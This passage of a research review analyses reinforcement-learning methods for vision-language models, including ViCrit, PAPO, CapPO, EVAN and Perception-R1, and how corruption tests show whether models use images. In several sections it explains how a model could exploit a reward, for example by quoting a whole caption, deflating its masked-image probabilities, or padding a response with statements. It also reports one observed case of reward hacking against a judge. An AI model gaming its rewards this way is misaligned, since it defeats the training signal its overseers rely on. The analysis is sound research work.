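Training on constructed scenes alone lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on ViRL39K, 15.0 on MathVista and 7.9 on BLINK. Most of the ViRL39K loss came from multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. On numerical and free-text questions, the model stayed within five points of the other trained models. The constructed set has no multiple-choice questions, so the model probably got worse at answering in that format rather than at interpreting images.

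A one-third share avoided this loss and produced 27.5 of the 33.0 points that the full constructed set added to discovery. However, the mixture added only 1.0 point on ViRL39K, compared with 3.9 points from training on ordinary questions alone.

### Finding an error planted in a caption

Coordinate plots suit this approach because a program draws them, so every answer is known. For photographs, having the model write a thorough description would test perception well, but the result is too long to check automatically. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model an image and a description with one wrong detail, and the model must quote the wrong words. People wrote the original descriptions, which average 196 words, and GPT-4 changed one detail in each, such as an object, a colour or a count. The reward is 0.9 for quoting the planted error and 0.1 for the right format.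 The training set has 875,000 altered descriptions of 384,000 images.

After this training, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's scores rose from 35.2% to 40.1% on MathVision, from 61.3% to 65.8% on VLMsAreBlind (simple visual judgements), and from 45.5% to 49.4% on CharXiv (questions about charts). The descriptions contained no mathematics problems, so Wang and colleagues argue that the model learned a general way of checking text against images.

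They also argue that finding these errors requires perceiving the entire scene. That is true for finding every error, but a weaker model could earn many rewards from the text alone. If a description mentions a red car twice and GPT-4 changes one mention to blue, the contradiction reveals the error. GPT-4's wording may also stand out from the human writing around it. Sampling answers without the images, as Ye and colleagues did before training, would measure how often such clues are enough to find the error.

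The matching rule may offer an even easier shortcut. It accepts extra words around the error if the model copies them exactly from the description. If the rule doesn't limit the length of the quote, a model could earn the full reward by quoting the entire description.

The gain on MathVision is weak evidence of better perception, because training on CLEVR questions with blank images also raised math scores. Repeating the training with the same altered descriptions but blank images would show how much of the gain depends on the photographs.

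### Turning a corruption test into an objective

Researchers can also change the objective instead of the task, so that it no longer rewards all correct answers equally. Xiao and colleagues found that many correct answers rested on misread images. After ordinary training on Geometry3K, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 38 of 50 MathVista problems but misread the image in 15 of those 38. Before training, it had misread the image in 11 of the 30 it solved. If the same happens during training, an answer-only reward reinforces the misreadings too.

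Perception-aware policy optimization, or PAPO, adds a corruption test to the objective. As Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, describe it, the method perturbs the image and pushes the model's answers to the original and perturbed images apart. With $I$ for the original image, $\tilde I$ for the perturbed one, $q$ for the question and $o$ for the response, the objective has the form

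$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PAPO}}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q,\tilde I)\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is positive, so training increases the divergence. A model that ignores the image gives the same probabilities in both cases, so its added term is zero.

A model can increase this term by reading the image better or by giving the same output a lower probability when the image is masked. Suppose the model is about to write the length 7.2 in the parallelogram problem. It gives that number a probability of 0.8 with the full diagram and 0.4 when a mask hides the label, so the number contributes log(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. Reading the full diagram with complete certainty would raise the contribution only to log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Lowering the masked probability to 0.01 would raise it to log(0.8/0.01), or 4.38, even though the model would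 read the full diagram no better than before. Learning not to guess the hidden label could reduce hallucination when information is missing, but it doesn't help with intact images.

Tu and colleagues compared a released PAPO model with their own GRPO model. The PAPO model averaged 47.2 on five mathematics benchmarks and 60.2 on five general ones, while the GRPO model averaged 48.3 and 61.0. The untrained model scored 44.8 and 59.5. PAPO therefore showed no advantage over GRPO here, but the two models came from different training runs with different settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of PAPO's added term.

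*Evidence-RL* closes part of this loophole by comparing the effect of masking the evidence with that of masking other regions of the same size. If a model becomes less certain whenever it sees a mask, its support for the answer drops about equally in both cases, so it gains nothing. But a model could still do well on this comparison by abandoning its answer only when the evidence is hidden, without reading the evidence more accurately when it is visible.

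*VES-RFT*, by Hou, Li and colleagues, measures the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's decision with and without the image, and rewards the change the image produces. A second reward depends on an automatic check of whether the objects the model mentions are in the image.

The second reward is necessary because entropy doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If a model gives four options equal probability without the image, its entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If the image makes it 90% sure of one option, with the remaining probability spread evenly, its entropy falls to about 0.43. The drop of 0.95 is the same whether that option is right or wrong. A model could also increase the drop by becoming less certain without the image.

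With this method, the share of LLaVA-7B's image descriptions that mention an absent object fell by 12.8 points. Accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are present, rose by 4.92%. These results are consistent with better grounding, but the direct check on objects might have produced much of the improvement by itself. The first measure would also fall if the model mentioned fewer objects, though that wouldn't explain the gain on POPE.

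### Learning from answers given without the evidence

Liu and colleagues' method, EVAN, uses masked images to find the wrong answers a model gives without the visual evidence, then trains the model not to give those answers when the evidence is visible. EVAN first selects training questions on which the image strongly affects the probability of a correct response, while keeping a range of question types. It then masks the most influential patches and samples responses to the masked image.

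EVAN picks one wrong response from these samples at random. If the response is too long or too unlikely given the intact image, the method discards it. Otherwise, the response joins the update as though the model had written it for the intact image, with the advantage

$$A_{\text{extra}}=-\min_i |A_i|,$$

where the $A_i$ are the advantages of the ordinary rollouts. If one of five ordinary rollouts is correct, their advantages are +2 and −0.5, so the extra response gets −0.5. If two are correct, it gets −0.82. The extra response thus never has a larger advantage, in absolute terms, than any ordinary rollout.

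In the parallelogram problem, the model might answer 24 when a mask hides the length 7.2. EVAN would then train the model to make 24 a less likely answer when it sees the full diagram. This targets a likely shortcut more directly than waiting for the model to make the same mistake in ordinary training.

But the update could simply teach the model that 24 is a bad answer to that question. Ordinary GRPO also penalises wrong answers, so penalising an extra one might help wherever it comes from. A fair control would add a wrong response sampled from the intact image and give it the same advantage. If EVAN still did better than this control, the masked evidence would be the likely reason.

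### Matching the image to a caption

PAPO pushes apart the model's answers to two inputs, whereas the method that Tu and colleagues propose, CapPO, pulls them together. Before training, a 72-billion-parameter model writes a caption $c$ for each image. During training, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{CapPO}}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}-\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q,c)\big),$$

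with $\alpha=0.01$. The idea is that a model that reads an image correctly should respond much as it would to an accurate description of it.

CapPO also changes the advantages inside the GRPO term. It measures how much each response's probability differs when the model has the caption instead of the image, and compares this divergence across the group. If a response's divergence is one standard deviation above the group average, CapPO multiplies a positive advantage by about 0.90 and a negative one by about 1.11.

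The table gives average scores over ten benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2 |
| GRPO | 54.7 |
| CapPO with adjusted advantages only | 55.0 |
| CapPO with the divergence term only | 55.3 |
| CapPO, captions from the 72-billion model | 56.4 |
| CapPO, captions from the 7-billion model | 56.0 |
| CapPO, captions from the 3-billion model | 55.6 |

Most of CapPO's improvement over GRPO doesn't require a stronger captioner, because captions from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model produced 1.3 of the 1.7 points gained. Captions from the larger model could still pass on its knowledge, especially since the captioner sees the question as well as the image.

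Tu and colleagues also had GPT-5 classify each model's wrong answers on the 1,000 MathVista questions. Their percentages imply about 158 perception errors for the untrained model, 153 after GRPO and 121 after CapPO, compared with about 150, 146 and 143 other errors. CapPO's advantage over GRPO therefore came almost entirely from fewer perception errors. This is better evidence of improved perception than the benchmark average, although it depends on GPT-5's judgement of where a response went wrong.

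CapPO's divergence term alone does not encourage a model to use the image. A model that ignores both the image and the caption responds the same way to each, so its divergence is zero, the best possible value. PAPO would give the same model the worst possible value. In CapPO, only the reward for correct answers discourages this behavior, and a model can get some of that reward without the image on many ordinary questions.

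### Rewarding accurate statements about the image

Another approach rewards what the model writes about the image. For Perception-R1, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro solve the Geometry3K training problems and kept the 1,442 solutions with correct answers. A text-only model then extracted short visual facts from these solutions. The researchers checked 100 of the resulting examples and found minor perceptual mistakes in four.

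During training, the same text-only model judges whether each fact appears in the response. If there are $m$ facts and $o_j$ is 1 when fact $j$ appears and 0 when it doesn't, the visual reward and the total are

$$r_v=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}o_j,\qquad r=\alpha r_f+\beta r_a+\gamma r_v+r_p.$$

Here $r_f$ and $r_a$ are the format and answer rewards, and $r_p$ penalises repetition. Suppose the facts for the parallelogram are JK is 4, KL is 7.2 and the height is 6. A response that swaps the two side lengths still gets the full answer reward but only a third of the visual reward.

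The average scores over eight benchmarks, calculated where necessary from the published results, show what each part contributes.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.6 |
| With repetition penalty only | 51.7 |
| With visual reward only | 51.6 |
| With both (Perception-R1) | 53.0 |
| With both, 20% of the judgements reversed | 51.5 |

The repetition penalty alone gained 1.1 of the 2.4 points, although it has nothing to do with vision. The score in the last row beats plain GRPO, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But it is no better than the score with the repetition penalty alone, so the visual reward seems to lose its benefit when a fifth of its judgements are wrong.

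Perception-R1's visual reward helped on both MathVerse and MMMU-Pro, but there is no sign that it helped more when the model had to read more from the image. On the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem inside the image, Perception-R1 beat GRPO by 3.0 points, the same margin as on the benchmark overall. On MMMU-Pro, it beat GRPO by 3.2 points with the question inside the image and by 4.2 points overall. If the reward mainly improved perception, the gain should have been largest when the whole problem was inside the image.

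The reward counts the true facts in a response but subtracts nothing for false ones, so a model can increase it by making many statements. When the researchers first added this reward, responses became more repetitive, so they introduced a penalty to counter this. The judge sees only text, so it can't check additional claims against the image. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the visual reward rose quickly, but the trained model scored lower than the untrained one on MathVerse (46.1% against 47.4%) and MathVision (24.2% against 25.1%).

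A model could also learn the facts without becoming better at reading diagrams. Training went through the 1,442 problems about 25 times, so the model could have memorised the facts. In a sample of 30 problems, eight of the 99 facts were already in the question text, and ten more required some reasoning. The other 81 could come only from the image.

*More Than the Final Answer* (Just, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o as a judge that does see the image. The model first describes the image, then reasons, then answers, and the judge decides whether the description is accurate and sufficient to solve the problem. The researchers compared two reward schemes. One adds the description reward to the answer reward, and the other gives the answer reward only if the description also passes.

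When the rewards are added, a good description with a wrong answer and a false description with a luckily correct answer each earn 0.55 points. With the gate, both earn only the 0.1 points for correct format. Scores are in percent, and the average covers five benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HallusionBench | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 62.6 |
| Answer and format rewards | 37.7 | 64.3 |
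| Description reward added | 47.3 | 66.6 |
| Description reward as a gate | 47.2 | 67.2 |

The answer-only reward raised the average score but lowered the HallusionBench score by 6.1 points, and the description reward more than reversed that loss. The gate was hardly better than adding the rewards. Part of the benefit may come from writing a description first, which only the models with a description reward had to do. Training a model to describe the image first but rewarding only its answer would separate the effect of writing a description from the effect of rewarding it.

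A judge with access to the image makes it harder to earn the reward by guessing, but the model can still learn which responses the judge scores highly. When Xiao and colleagues replaced their list of facts with a vision-language model that scored each response against the image, the visual reward levelled off after about 100 steps. The answer reward then fell behind that of Perception-R1, which they interpret as reward hacking.

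### Blind training as a control for added rewards

Ye and colleagues could attribute their gain to images because the same training with gray canvases produced almost none of it. For an added reward or objective term, one blind run is not enough, because ordinary GRPO already improves models without images. The relevant quantity is how much the addition helps with real images beyond what it adds with blank ones:

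$$\big(a_{\text{new, real}}-a_{\text{GRPO, real}}\big)-\big(a_{\text{new, blank}}-a_{\text{GRPO, blank}}\big).$$

Here $a$ is accuracy with real test images, and the labels give the method and the training images. For Perception-R1, the first bracket is 53.0 − 50.6, or 2.4 points. If the same rewards also added 2.4 points when the training images were blank, none of the improvement would depend on seeing the diagrams during training, and if they added nothing, all of it would.

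The ablations of Perception-R1 and CapPO all use real training images, so they don't measure the second bracket. The headline results of ViCrit and VES-RFT don't include the comparison needed to measure it either. For PAPO, blanking both the original and perturbed images makes the added term zero and the run identical to blind GRPO. The second bracket is then zero by construction, and the control can't show whether the model gained by reading intact images better or by becoming less certain about corrupted ones. Telling these apart requires testing perception on intact images directly, for example with counterfactual pairs.

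## When can the result of a corruption test be trusted?

A corruption test compares scores with and without some piece of information. The comparison is informative only if the corruption removes that information and changes nothing else, and if the gap is too large to be due to chance. Even then, the test may measure something other than what the researchers intended. The most serious weaknesses in the evidence so far are that it comes from single training runs and relies almost entirely on Qwen models.

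### Is the information really gone?

Deleting the text of a geometry problem can leave most of the problem in place. In the parallelogram problem, the diagram still shows the lengths, and there are only a few sensible things to calculate from them. So when Gengwei Zhang and colleagues removed the text from their training questions, the models could still practise on many real problems.

Replacing the diagram with a blank image may not remove any information the model needs, because the text may state everything that the diagram shows. On the text-dominant version of MathVerse, the 7-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning post-training scored 50.51% with blank images. An average over all versions of MathVerse combines these questions with others that need the diagram.

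Removing both the text and the image would give a baseline for measuring how much accuracy each supports on its own. If a model scores 20% without the text and 5% without either, the image alone supports about 15 points of accuracy. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues applied their corruptions one at a time, so their results don't include this baseline.

Random guessing rarely scores zero on a benchmark. According to Renrui Zhang and colleagues, 37.6% of MathVerse's problems are free-form. The rest are multiple-choice, with the right answers spread almost evenly over A to D, so random guessing would score about 16% overall. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 34.82% with real images and 19.14% with blank ones. With blank images, it kept 55% of its raw score but only about a fifth of its score above chance. In *MathVista* (2023), 55.2% of the 6,141 questions are multiple-choice, so blank-image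 scores on that benchmark also include many correct guesses.

### Does the substitute do anything else?

A neutral substitute would remove the image's information without affecting the model in any other way. None of the common ones is obviously neutral.

| Substitute | What it removes | What it may leave or add |
|---|---|---|
| Gray or black canvas | The picture's content | An empty picture, which may trigger a default answer |
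| No image | The content and the visual tokens | A shorter prompt, which may trigger a refusal |
| Another image | The right content | Wrong lengths, labels or objects |
| Shuffled visual tokens | The arrangement of the picture | Some information about colours, objects and text |
| Random noise or zeros as features | The content | Numbers that no real picture would produce |
| Learned null embedding | The content | Whatever it picked up in its own training |

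Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compared four of these. Their method, SAFE, runs a model twice for every word it writes, once with the image's features and once with a substitute. For each candidate word $w$ it calculates

$$\Delta(w)=\log P_{\text{image}}(w)-\log P_{\text{substitute}}(w).$$

A small difference means that the image gives the word little support, and SAFE then makes the model less likely to choose it. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, on MMHalBench, where a GPT judge grades answers from 0 to 6. Substituting zeros gave an average grade of 3.55. A null embedding, trained on 100 images to represent the absence of an image, gave 3.48. Shuffled visual tokens gave 3.22 and random noise 3.15. Ordinary decoding scored about 1.5.

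The similar results for zeros and the learned embedding are some evidence that zeros don't disrupt the model in an unusual way. But the experiment ranks substitutes by how well SAFE suppresses hallucinations with them, and a substitute could rank highly without being neutral. The benchmark has only 96 questions. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of at least 0.2, which is too large to rank the top two. SAFE also replaces the features after the vision encoder, whereas most corruption tests replace the image before encoding.

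The same method can also fail to detect that a model uses the image. In InstructBLIP, another older model, $\Delta$ stayed close to zero. Zhipeng Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the component that connects its vision encoder to its language model, in which learned inputs outweigh the image. Yet on one part of POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are in an image, InstructBLIP answered 89.31% of the questions correctly, which would be hard to do without using the image.

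Comparing results from two image substitutes shows whether a conclusion depends on which substitute is used. Ye and colleagues tested their 3-billion-parameter models on Geometry3K both with a gray canvas and with no image.

| Training | Real test image | Gray canvas | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Real images | 41.3% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Gray canvases | 30.0% | 10.4% | 10.0% |

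The untrained model scored 2.2 points higher with a gray canvas than with no image. After training on real images, the two scores differed by only half a point. Removing the real image lowered the untrained model's score by 8.5 points with the gray canvas and 10.7 with no image. It lowered the trained model's score by 30.4 or 30.9 points, depending on the substitute. The loss therefore roughly tripled after training, whichever substitute was used.

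A more direct check is to attach the substitute image to problems that never had an image, such as those in MATH-500. These problems have no visual information to lose, so any change in accuracy is a side effect of the substitute. This check could also help explain why blank images lowered scores on the text-dominant version of MathVerse, where the text is complete.

Side effects of corruption can distort training methods as well as tests. Liu and colleagues warn that crude corruptions can give a model unfamiliar inputs, but they use a blank image as the reference point when they measure how much a response depends on the picture. Suppose the average log-probability of a response is −0.5 with the diagram and −1.0 with a blank image, which gives a score of 0.5. If the unfamiliarity of the blank image lowered the second value further, to −1.25, the score would rise to 0.6, and the question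 would seem to depend on the image more than it does.

Even a score of zero depends partly on how the model reacts to the substitute image. On the coordinate scenes built by Ye and colleagues, the trained models never answered correctly when shown a gray canvas, because they gave default responses that are not among the possible answers. A model with equally little information would score about 7% by guessing among the 14 possible coordinates.

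### Does the caption contain the needed facts?

Li and colleagues base their alignment score on descriptions that are supposed to be equivalent to the images, but they don't explain where the descriptions came from.

An accurate description can still omit the facts needed to answer the question. For example, "a parallelogram with a height of 6 cm" is true of the diagram but doesn't give the perimeter. If the descriptions contained the needed facts for only 70% of the questions, the alignment score could hardly exceed 70%, however good the model. OpenMMReasoner's score of 61 after reinforcement learning would then be close to the maximum, and further improvement in the model might not raise it much.

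A description can also contain too much, such as part of the reasoning. The tested model would then need less reasoning with the description than with the image.

For scenes drawn by a program, researchers can list the facts needed to answer each question and check whether the caption includes them. For other images, they could give the captions to a stronger text-only model and keep only the questions it can answer. The check has to cover the actual test questions, because in experiments by Ye and colleagues, captions were nearly as good as images for scenes with eight points but far worse for scenes with 20.

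### Using the image is not the same as learning from it

A model that fails without the image must be using it, but it may have learned nothing from images in training. In the table of Geometry3K results, the untrained model lost 8.5 points when gray canvases replaced the test images, and the model trained on gray canvases lost 19.6. The model's dependence on the image more than doubled even though this training included no real images.

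Separating the two requires a blind run that matches the normal run in everything except the images. Ye and colleagues trained their main model on the coordinate scenes for 100 steps in four segments. Each restart cleared the optimizer's running averages and replaced the original model with the current one as the reference for the drift penalty. They therefore compared normal and blind training at step 30, before the first restart.

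### Equal scores can hide different skills

Similar average scores don't show that blind and normal training taught a model the same thing. The 7-billion-parameter model of Gengwei Zhang and colleagues averaged 53.52 after normal training on Geometry3K and 53.15 after training with blank images. But the blank-trained model scored 1.30 points higher on MathVerse and 0.26 higher on MathVision, and about 1.5 points lower on both MathVista and We-Math. These differences could be noise or a sign of different skills, and we can't tell which from the average.

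A test of a narrower skill can reveal a difference between normal and blind training. In Ye and colleagues' smaller model, both helped about equally with reading marked points, but blind training made the model slightly worse at finding named points.

Researchers can also compare which questions each model gets right. One measure of overlap between two sets of questions is the Jaccard index, the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Ye and colleagues used it to compare the find-and-bind pairs that each of three blind-trained models could no longer solve. The average overlap was 0.661, compared with 0.011 for random sets of the same sizes.

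The same calculation would work for newly solved questions. Suppose two normal runs share 60% of the questions they newly solve. If a normal run and a blind run also share about 60%, the two kinds of training probably help with the same questions. If they share only 30%, the two kinds probably don't, even if the total scores are equal.

Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence that two results are equal, because a small or noisy test rarely detects a difference even when one exists. An equivalence test, like the one Ye and colleagues used for find-and-bind, instead requires evidence that the results are close. The researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, and call two results equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction.

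### A right answer doesn't reveal how the model got there

Gengwei Zhang and colleagues describe their corruptions as a way to make models reason by hallucination. When a model answers correctly with a blank image, they count this as successful hallucinated reasoning. But they score only the final answers and illustrate the reasoning with a case study.

A model can answer a question with a blank image correctly without inventing anything, by solving the problem from the text, recalling a similar one or guessing. On the text-dominant version of MathVerse, it does not need to invent measurements. On Geometry3K, the untrained models probably did not guess among four options, because that would produce 25% accuracy and they scored only 7.6% and 9.7%. They probably answered without the options, in which case a lucky guess might be a common angle such as 60 degrees.

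They suggest that blind training improves the model because some rewarded responses combine invented measurements with sound reasoning, and training strengthens the reasoning. This is plausible, but one example can't show how common such responses are. If most rewarded responses were bare guesses, something else would have to explain the improvement.

Researchers could take a random sample of the correct responses to blank images and sort them by whether the model solved the problem from the text, guessed, or derived the answer from invented facts. For the last group, they could change an invented fact and let the model continue from there. If a model invents sides of 8 and 3.2, and its answer changes from 22.4 to 24.4 when the 8 is changed to a 9, the invented length contributed to the answer.

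### How big a gap is more than noise?

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.23 over the four benchmarks after training with random images, compared with 53.52 after normal training. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues present this as striking. The lead comes entirely from MathVerse, where random-image training was 2.34 points ahead, and MathVista, where it was 1.40 ahead. It was 0.06 behind on We-Math and 0.86 behind on MathVision.

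Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of test questions. Suppose that on 150 of MathVista's 1,000 test questions, one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models were equally good, their scores would typically differ by about √150 ≈ 12 questions, or 1.2 points. A lead of 1.40 points could therefore easily arise by chance.

The uncertainty is harder to calculate for MathVerse because it repeats each problem in several versions. The published percentages are consistent with 788 problems in five versions each. Chance would typically produce a difference of 0.6 points if the versions were independent, and 1.4 points if all five versions of a problem always had the same outcome. The 2.34-point lead could therefore be clear or marginal.

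Training adds another source of noise, since a second run with a different random seed would give a different model. The study reports one score per condition and no intervals. If repeated runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.7, which is the size of the reported lead. Each condition would need about four runs for a true gap of that size to reach two standard errors.

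Larger effects are easier to trust. On the coordinate scenes, Ye and colleagues found that normal training beat blind training by an average of 35.4 points over four seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between seeds.

The scores of Li and colleagues have a more basic problem, because the paper never gives the number of test questions. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

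$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 50%, the standard error is 5.0 points with 100 questions and 2.2 points with 500. The reasoning test uses MATH-500. If the researchers had used all 500 problems, scores would be multiples of 0.2 points, and only about one in five would be a whole number. Yet all 30 reasoning scores in the merging and freezing experiments are whole numbers, while the benchmark scores for the same frozen models have decimals, such as 46.5. The most likely explanation is that the researchers used about 100 problems.

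ReVisual-R1 gained seven points in reasoning from reinforcement learning, the largest such gain among the three recipes. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of test problems. If one problem in five switched between right and wrong, chance would typically move the score by 4.5 points with 100 problems but only 2.0 with 500. A seven-point gain would therefore be weak evidence of an improvement with 100 problems and strong evidence with 500.

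The Hugging Face model card for the cold-start checkpoint, *qwen2 5vl 3b sft*, doesn't give the number of questions either, but it explains why the cold-start model scored 26 on reasoning in the freezing experiment when OpenMMReasoner's cold-start model scored 78 in the merging experiment. According to the card, the freezing experiment started from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, while the merging experiment used 7-billion-parameter models.

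The two experiments therefore can't directly confirm each other. The researchers also mapped what the layers do only in the larger model, and the smaller model's layers may have different functions.

### Would other models behave the same way?

Li and colleagues list 30 recipes for reinforcement learning on images. Of these, 28 use a Qwen vision-language model, and another starts from QwQ, a language model from the same company. The recipes vary more in their training questions. Six use only mathematics, 12 combine it with other visual tasks, and 12 use only other visual tasks. But the controlled experiments with blind training have mostly used mathematics and physics questions.

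The few comparisons with other model families cover testing without images, but not training without them. Ye and colleagues found that when they removed the images from free-form ViRL39K questions, Google's Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both scored zero on find-and-bind pairs without images. So Qwen is not the only family that can answer ordinary questions without images, but these results can't show whether Gemma-3 or InternVL3 would also improve if trained without images.

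*Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a specific reason to doubt that they would. It studied text-only models trained with rewards that carry little or no information about which answers are right. Qwen models can still get better at mathematics under such rewards, while other families generally don't. This may be because the training brings out habits that Qwen models already have. As Ye and colleagues note, it remains an open question whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or makes existing ones easier to elicit.

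The result of a corruption test may not hold even across a single model family. In the OLMo-2 experiments described earlier, two checkpoints of the same model responded differently to the same random rewards.

Benchmark contamination is another possible explanation. If the pre-training data included the test questions, the model may have partly memorized the answers, and further training on similar questions could make it produce them more often. Geometry3K, MathVista and MathVerse were all public before Qwen2.5-VL appeared in 2025, so its pre-training data could have included their questions. A model can still give a memorized answer when the image is removed, so a high blind score would then reflect memory more than clues in the text.

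Changing a number in the diagram is a simple way to test whether a model has memorized the answer. If 7.2 becomes 8.2 in the parallelogram problem, the perimeter becomes 24.4. A model that still answers 22.4 may be remembering the original, although it could also have misread the label. Newly generated questions rule out memorized answers, as long as the correct answers don't follow a familiar pattern.

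Researchers could test whether the rewards matter by training four versions of a model, one for each combination of real or blank images and correct or random rewards. In the study by Ye and colleagues, training on gray canvases with correct rewards added 12.5 points on Geometry3K. If random rewards added 10 points under the same conditions, reinforcing correct answers would account for at most a small part of the gain. In the coordinate scenes, a Qwen model's accuracy on the discovery task fell slightly after blind training, so such training doesn't improve the model on every task.

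### A protocol for a sound test

1. Decide in advance whether the claim is that the model uses images, that it learned from them, or that it acquired a particular skill. Set the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Choose questions that the untrained model sometimes answers correctly with the image and almost never without it. Include new questions, written or generated after the model's release, and calculate the score for guessing.
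3. Remove the image in at least two ways, for example with a gray canvas and with no image. Try each substitute that stays in the prompt on text-only problems to measure its side effects. If captions replace images, check that they contain the needed facts.
4. Train matched models on real and blank images, with the same starting checkpoint, questions, reward and number of steps. Add versions with random rewards.
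5. Test every model with real and corrupted images, and use counterfactual pairs to test the skill in question.
6. Repeat each training run with at least three or four seeds. Report intervals that reflect both the seeds and the questions, and publish the result for every question so that others can compare the models directly.
7. Read a random sample of the correct answers to corrupted questions before describing how the model reached them.
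8. Repeat the main comparison with a model from outside the Qwen family and with questions from outside mathematics.
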